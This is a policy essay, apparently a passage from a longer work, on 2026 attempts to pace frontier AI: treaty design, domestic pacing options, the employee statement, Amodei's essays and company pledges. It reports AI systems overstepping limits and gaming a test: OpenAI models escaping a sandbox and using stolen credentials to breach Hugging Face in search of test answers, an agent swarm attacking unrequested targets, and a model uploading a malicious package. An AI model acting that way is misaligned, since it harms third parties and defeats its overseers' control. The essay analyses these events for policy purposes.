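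Verification also can't stop a country from breaking the agreement openly. The draft relies on sanctions to deal with such a country and, as a last resort, on action to disrupt its project. The country might move fast, because it could start training on chips that had been idle or running models for customers.

The rivals would also have to agree on how the limits end. Finke examined eight sets of arms-control and environmental agreements and found that none had specific criteria for ending the agreement once it had achieved its purpose. He suggests a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for raising the limit. He would also let members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice. He chose four months because that is roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre, so members could respond before an outsider caught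 up.

### Slowing American companies first

A government can check its own companies much more easily than it can check a rival state, because it can fine them, search them and protect employees who report them. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for doing so.

| Option | What companies would have to do | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
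| Temporary pause | Use all their computing power to serve customers | Progress resumes when it ends |
| Shares of computing power | For example, 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research | Firms may disguise research as customer service |
| Older models only | Use only models at least nine months old to help develop AI | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
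| Limit on risk | Keep the estimated risk of catastrophe below a set level | Estimates are subjective, and officials could abuse them |

The second option would leave 5 per cent of computing power for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish their safety research, so that anyone who passed off other work as safety research would be giving the results to competitors. Auditors with the same access as employees would check the figures.

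The fourth option is the project's favourite in principle. Its example assumes that developing AI at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40 per cent while the United States stayed ahead of China. That is the total risk if three companies are each allowed a risk of roughly 1 per cent a month for 17 months (1 − 0.99⁵¹). By comparison, American aviation rules aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Anyone who accepts the project's estimates should see domestic pacing as a stopgap and want an international agreement soon.

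The project estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms. The draft treaty puts the catch-up time at about six months. On either estimate, the United States could slow down for a while without falling behind, and speed up again if China came close. The plan would fail if officials noticed China's progress too late, or if Chinese companies needed American models less than the project thinks.

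### Thirteen years of talks about autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for weapons that can choose and attack targets without human control. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The agreement leaves open whether any rules will be binding. Experts have until 2028 to work out what an accord might contain.

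News agencies differed on the decision by countries at UN talks on killer robots to hold more talks. In *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), carried by ABC News, the Associated Press wrote that efforts to set firm rules "ran aground". In *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), carried by The New Indian Express, AFP described the same decision as opening a path to an agreement.

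The countries best able to build these weapons did the most to weaken the text, which someone who thinks AI is unstoppable could cite as evidence. Activists say drones that pick their own targets have already carried out strikes in a few conflicts. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Frederico Meyer, the ambassador of Brazil, which had wanted negotiations to begin at once.

But the meeting took place under a convention with 128 members that decides by consensus, so any member could have blocked the result, and none did. In 1995 members of the same convention banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had used them widely. The ban passed partly because the major powers had little interest in such lasers, whereas they do want autonomous weapons. Governments that tire of the consensus rule can negotiate elsewhere, as Canada and others did to ban landmines in 1997,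 though the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty.

A limit on frontier AI could begin with only the United States and China, which makes it simpler to negotiate than an agreement that 128 governments must accept. But it could not bypass the major powers as the landmine treaty did, because companies train most frontier models in those two countries.

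## The attempt of 2026 to slow frontier AI

In 2026, many of the people who train frontier models asked for a way to slow their development. Their attempt tests the inevitability claim better than a survey can, because they already knew the arguments, could act on them and had real rivals.

The 2026 attempt to slow frontier AI grew out of a worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the design and training of their successors, and each generation may build the next faster than people could. Nolan (2026) recounts in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic published research in June arguing that Claude already wrote the large majority of the code going into the company's own software. Anthropic added that the world had no tools to pace AI development if it kept accelerating.

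That same summer, the Trump administration showed that it could hold back a model when it wanted to. It used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and it made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had broken out of a closed test environment. They found a previously unknown flaw that gave them internet access, then used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. They were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

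Nobody was hurt. But OpenAI had pledged to pause development if a model reached the "critical" risk level in its safety policy, and Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the episode might have reached that level. OpenAI had not confirmed this by the end of July.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI might soon become too capable for anyone to understand or control, that society might need the option to buy time, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

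The signatories asked for a way to slow frontier AI development, as The Decoder noted, but did not ask anyone to slow it yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause".

The copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), saved on the first day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By mid-September there were nearly 1,400. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, quotes a count from the first evening that uses LinkedIn's figures for company size.

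| Company | Employees | Signatories | Share who signed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |

At most one in ten employees of each company had signed, but those who had were unusually senior. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, was conspicuously absent.

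The request committed its signatories to so little that people who disagreed about what should come next could all sign it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a deadly race and had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

Nate Soares, who had argued at Harvard in March that AI could cause human extinction, thought the wording far too soft. He read the statement's opening remark that a better future with AI "is not guaranteed" as a polite way of saying that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2 to 20 per cent chance of destroying civilisation or one above 90 per cent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz largely shares his fears but defends the vagueness, arguing that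 fewer people would have signed a blunter statement.

Most of these people risked little by signing, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they would give up. The publicity probably mattered more, because a company that fears its rivals will race has some reason to reconsider when their chief scientists call for slowing AI. The day after the statement appeared, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios.

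### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. In January he had called substantial slowing untenable.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, a swarm of AI agents at Hugging Face had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and some agents had sacrificed themselves for the group. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, perhaps doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He said milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in one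 of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which Python programmers download code.

Amodei also explained why he had not supported the call for a pause in 2023. He thought the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from them. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He called current models a "gold mine" of evidence about what goes wrong, and thought an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

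This is a good answer to people who ask what a slowdown would be for. It also illustrates Collingridge's dilemma, since the evidence Amodei was waiting for arrived after the industry had become much larger and harder to slow.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
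2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law is an obstacle.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the second step would slow anyone down, and Anthropic could not take it alone. The evaluators would check that companies kept to the limits. Their role has a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

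People also left the companies that month and the next. The best known was Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic drew much public attention to the danger. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, though he judged current models low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026).

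### The replies

Within days, heads of other large AI companies had joined Amodei's call (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Altman and Musk responded favourably. But Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, observed on 15 September that the rest of the industry had hardly engaged with the details.

In Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), Leicht says that companies would first have to agree on what "paced" development means. They could limit what models can do, how much computing power goes into research, or how they divide resources between running old models and building new ones. Then they would need a way to check one another. Finally, the government would have to remove legal barriers and bind any company that refused to join, because one defector could leave the world in almost as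 much danger as before.

President Trump indicated that he was not interested, and Leicht thought Congress was unlikely to act in time. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering". Singer attributes the dismissal partly to China's fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain its economy. He thinks Beijing's position could change as Chinese companies find more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

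On 29 September Trump brought the heads of the industry to the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord he called "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its terms as voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. None of these limits how fast a company may develop AI. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

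OpenAI spent the same day presenting products designed to make AI more capable and independent. During Altman's speech, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

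The American and Chinese governments had gone slightly further with each other. During a Chinese state visit to Washington in late September, they took steps towards a dialogue on AI, due in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November the two sides would keep competing but had to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that negotiators would meet in Shenzhen to share testing methods and set up a direct line for warning each other about serious incidents.

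The talks were still to come on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

An incident channel does not slow AI development, but it could still be useful in a race driven by fear. A government whose systems are attacked by an escaped foreign model needs to know quickly whether the attack was deliberate. The channel would also give each side practice in telling the other something embarrassing. It is much easier to agree on than a limit because neither side has to give up any progress.

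### Amodei's second essay and its critics

Amodei's own company, Anthropic, invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine its internal data and interview its staff. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as quickly as a year earlier, despite Amodei's appeals for a slowdown (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). METR thought help from AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

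Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many people at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and in tests the companies had found them hard to contain or control. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought training should stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

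Anthropic is right that a ban on releases alone might leave the fastest part of the race untouched and hide it from the public.

Six days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. In June he had wanted the government to be able to block a model's release. According to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he now wanted to block both the training and the deployment of models whose capabilities outran their safeguards.

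Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes much of this, including Amodei's view that states should stay free to pass stricter laws and that obeying a federal law should not protect companies from being sued. His main objection is to Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which the company builds frontier models carefully and its rivals copy its practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and so draws its rivals into both races. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", and he complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small.

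Amodei concedes part of the objection when he writes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In terms of the test for joining a race, he admits that s, the danger added by extra speed, is above zero. He thinks the gain from better practices outweighs it, and he offers some evidence for that gain. When candidates join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. But he also says the method works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could have had some of the benefit while adding less to the speed.

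### What the companies did

| Step | Who took it | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave evaluators employee-like access | Anthropic | Under way |
| Moved the start of the next model's training from November to January | Anthropic | Under way, and may last longer |
| Moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to safety projects | Anthropic | Announced |
| Waits 14 days before a new model helps to build others | Anthropic | Announced |
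| Shut down the prototype that attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI | Done in July |
| Safety teams, outside auditors and plans for technical controls | All six signatories of the accord | Due by 31 December |
| Minimum standards for those controls | All six signatories of the accord | Due by 31 January |

Altman also said on a podcast in July that OpenAI had at least partly stopped to fix its alignment problems, according to Mowshowitz.

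The dates in the last two rows come from a White House statement of 3 December, since the September accord had set none. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The delay to Anthropic's training is the only step in the table that clearly postpones a more powerful model. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models,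 which the Associated Press does not mention.

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are usually at most a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival and 12 to 23 per cent of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese models, so by this measure the delay was a real sacrifice.

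The delay looks much smaller beside METR's finding. The estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Suppose Anthropic stopped all its research for six weeks in a year, which is more than it has done. The table measures a year's progress in weeks of work at the earlier rate.

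| Speed compared with the earlier rate | Progress in a full year | Progress with a six-week stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 times | 68 weeks | 60 weeks |
| 2 times | 104 weeks | 92 weeks |
| 3 times | 156 weeks | 138 weeks |

The company would advance faster than before even at the bottom of METR's range. If its rate of progress doubled, it would have to stop for half the year to return to its earlier rate.

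The 14-day wait might matter more eventually, because the faster recursive self-improvement gets, the more the wait slows it. If a new generation of models takes 180 days, waiting 14 more days before using it to help build the next slows the cycle by only 7 per cent. If a generation takes 42 days, the wait slows the cycle by 25 per cent, and if it takes 14 days, by half. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers can keep using the older model while they wait, and a company can drop a voluntary rule just when the delay becomes significant.

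AI companies kept releasing models between the two essays. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored about twice as high as its predecessor on a test of paid freelance work, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Amodei had never proposed stopping releases, and he had warned that progress would "still seem fast" under pacing. But customers and rivals saw no slowdown, and companies judge what their rivals are doing partly by what they sell.

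METR's report shows that outside access can produce information a company might prefer not to publish. The finding embarrassed Anthropic two weeks before it sold shares to the public. But Anthropic redacted part of the report and had chosen the reviewers, so Landemore and Tang's objection to evaluators selected by companies still applies. A company that selects its evaluators can presumably also stop inviting them.

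### Why people changed their minds

Amodei attributes his change of position to two events, although the arguments for slowing down had hardly changed since 2023. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project had similarly said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more than theory would. Mowshowitz also says that before the Hugging Face breach he opposed making companies slow down with the tools then available, but that afterwards he thought OpenAI might need to halt.

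The breach alone didn't determine what people concluded from it, though. Officials in Washington knew about it and concluded that companies should police themselves. Someone who had never heard of misaligned AI could have taken it for an ordinary security failure, to be fixed with stronger protections. Amodei and Mowshowitz saw an early version of something that researchers had been predicting for years. People had probably learned from earlier arguments what to look for and what it would mean.

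One researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes used to think that slowing down was pointless, like slightly delaying a roller coaster. He changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents sped up the best alignment researchers he knew. He reasoned that six extra months could now produce far more safety research.

Pressure from staff is harder to assess. Amodei signed the July statement alongside 545 colleagues, so employees were not forcing a reluctant chief executive to give way. Still, AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, and Amodei's story about job candidates shows that he thinks they can change a company's policy by choosing where to work. This is a form of bargaining, since a company can adopt a safety practice to keep its researchers without accepting the argument for it.

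Commercial interest may also have played a part. Anthropic made its first appeal ten weeks before it sold shares to the public and announced its delay eleven days after the sale, when it already had the money. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, adding roughly $260 billion to the company's value. Investors evidently did not punish it for slowing down, which is evidence against the view that the market makes restraint impossible. But the share price had been volatile for days, and one day's trading doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. They might have reacted very differently to a six-month delay.

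One episode is not enough to separate these causes. The breach, the petition, the resignations and the flotation all fell within about four months, and most of what is known about the executives' reasons comes from the executives themselves. Comparing the companies helps a little. OpenAI had the worst incident, but Anthropic took more of the documented steps, so the shock of an incident cannot be the whole explanation. Anthropic's founders had feared AI for longer, and its staff signed the statement at three times the rate of OpenAI's. But Anthropic also had the strongest commercial position, so the comparison does not rule out self-interest.

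Amodei's view also changed less than the titles of his essays suggest. In January he hoped for a "slight moderation" that would use up some of the democracies' lead. In November he rejected a pause and delayed one training run by six weeks. He changed his mind most about whom to restrain. In January he wanted a shortage of chips to restrain mainly autocracies, but by November he wanted laws that would bind Anthropic as well.

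### Did the calls serve the companies that made them?

Five days after Amodei's first essay, Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The company was preparing to sell shares, had just finished two profitable quarters and was telling investors about a market worth $30 trillion. A slowdown would suit Anthropic if established companies kept their places while newcomers struggled to pay for evaluators and audits.

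The suspicion is reasonable, but other companies' reactions don't quite fit it. If a slowdown would lock in the order of the race, the companies trailing Anthropic should have objected. Instead, Altman and Musk responded favourably, and senior people at Meta and at Thinking Machines, a smaller company, signed the July statement. However, a company that is behind might welcome a slowdown because it expects to catch up. Self-interest can explain nearly any reaction, so the charge is hard to refute and not very informative.

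A company's voluntary sacrifices are better evidence. Anthropic gave up six weeks of a short lead and moved more than 100 of its technical staff away from frontier work, though its rivals did not have to do the same. A company that only wanted to burden newcomers could have lobbied for paperwork instead. But these sacrifices are modest for a company valued at well over a trillion dollars.

Karpf's more important objection is to letting the industry regulate itself at all, however sincere Amodei and its other leaders are. He agrees that commercial races make AI more dangerous, and he says that nothing about AI's future is inevitable because regulation changes what companies find profitable. So he and Amodei disagree mainly about who should decide. The second essay partly meets his objection by calling for mandatory tests by government agencies or testers they license. But until such a law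 passes, Anthropic decides how long its own delay lasts, and the public has no say.

### Where the attempt stalled

By December Anthropic had slowed one project, but companies had not agreed to slow down together, partly because of rivalry. Anthropic's delay is evidence against the strongest claim about competition, that it leaves a company no room to slow down. The delay does not show that there was no competitive pressure, because a company that is ahead can give up some of its lead.

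Antitrust law was another obstacle to an agreement between the companies. It exists to stop cartels from limiting supply and raising prices, so competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking it. Amodei admits that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult, and Leicht notes an argument that the president could use antitrust provisions to stop companies from coordinating. This obstacle is a political choice, because Congress could exempt safety agreements under public supervision, though it would have to make sure that companies did not use them to fix prices.

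In Washington, the obstacle looks more like ideology than fear of being overtaken. Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and Trump had vowed not to "stifle" the technology. In the worked example of the two developers, a government like this prefers racing alone to joint restraint, so a credible Chinese promise to slow down would not be enough to change its policy. Yet the same administration had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market in June. It was willing to hold back particular models for national security reasons, but it objected to slowing down as a general aim. Evidence that fast development itself threatens national security might therefore persuade it more than appeals to caution.

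Distrust appears to matter most in Beijing. Chinese officials can cite Amodei's essays as evidence that pacing is a way to contain China. He wants a slowdown that does not sacrifice the American lead, and he wants to coordinate with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz lists three bills on chips and exports among his requests. To Beijing, the offer is that both countries slow down while China, which is behind, stays short of chips.

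A fair reply is that the first two steps of Amodei's plan bind American companies and require nothing of China, and a country that wanted only to contain its rival would be unlikely to begin by slowing its own companies. The export controls are meant to make an American slowdown safe by keeping China from using the time to overtake the United States. Jervis's security dilemma applies here too, because a measure that protects one side's lead looks to the other side like an attempt to make that lead permanent.

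The United States could make its intentions clearer by offering to relax some controls in return for limits that inspectors could check. Amodei would probably refuse, since he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and nobody could take the chips back if China broke the agreement.
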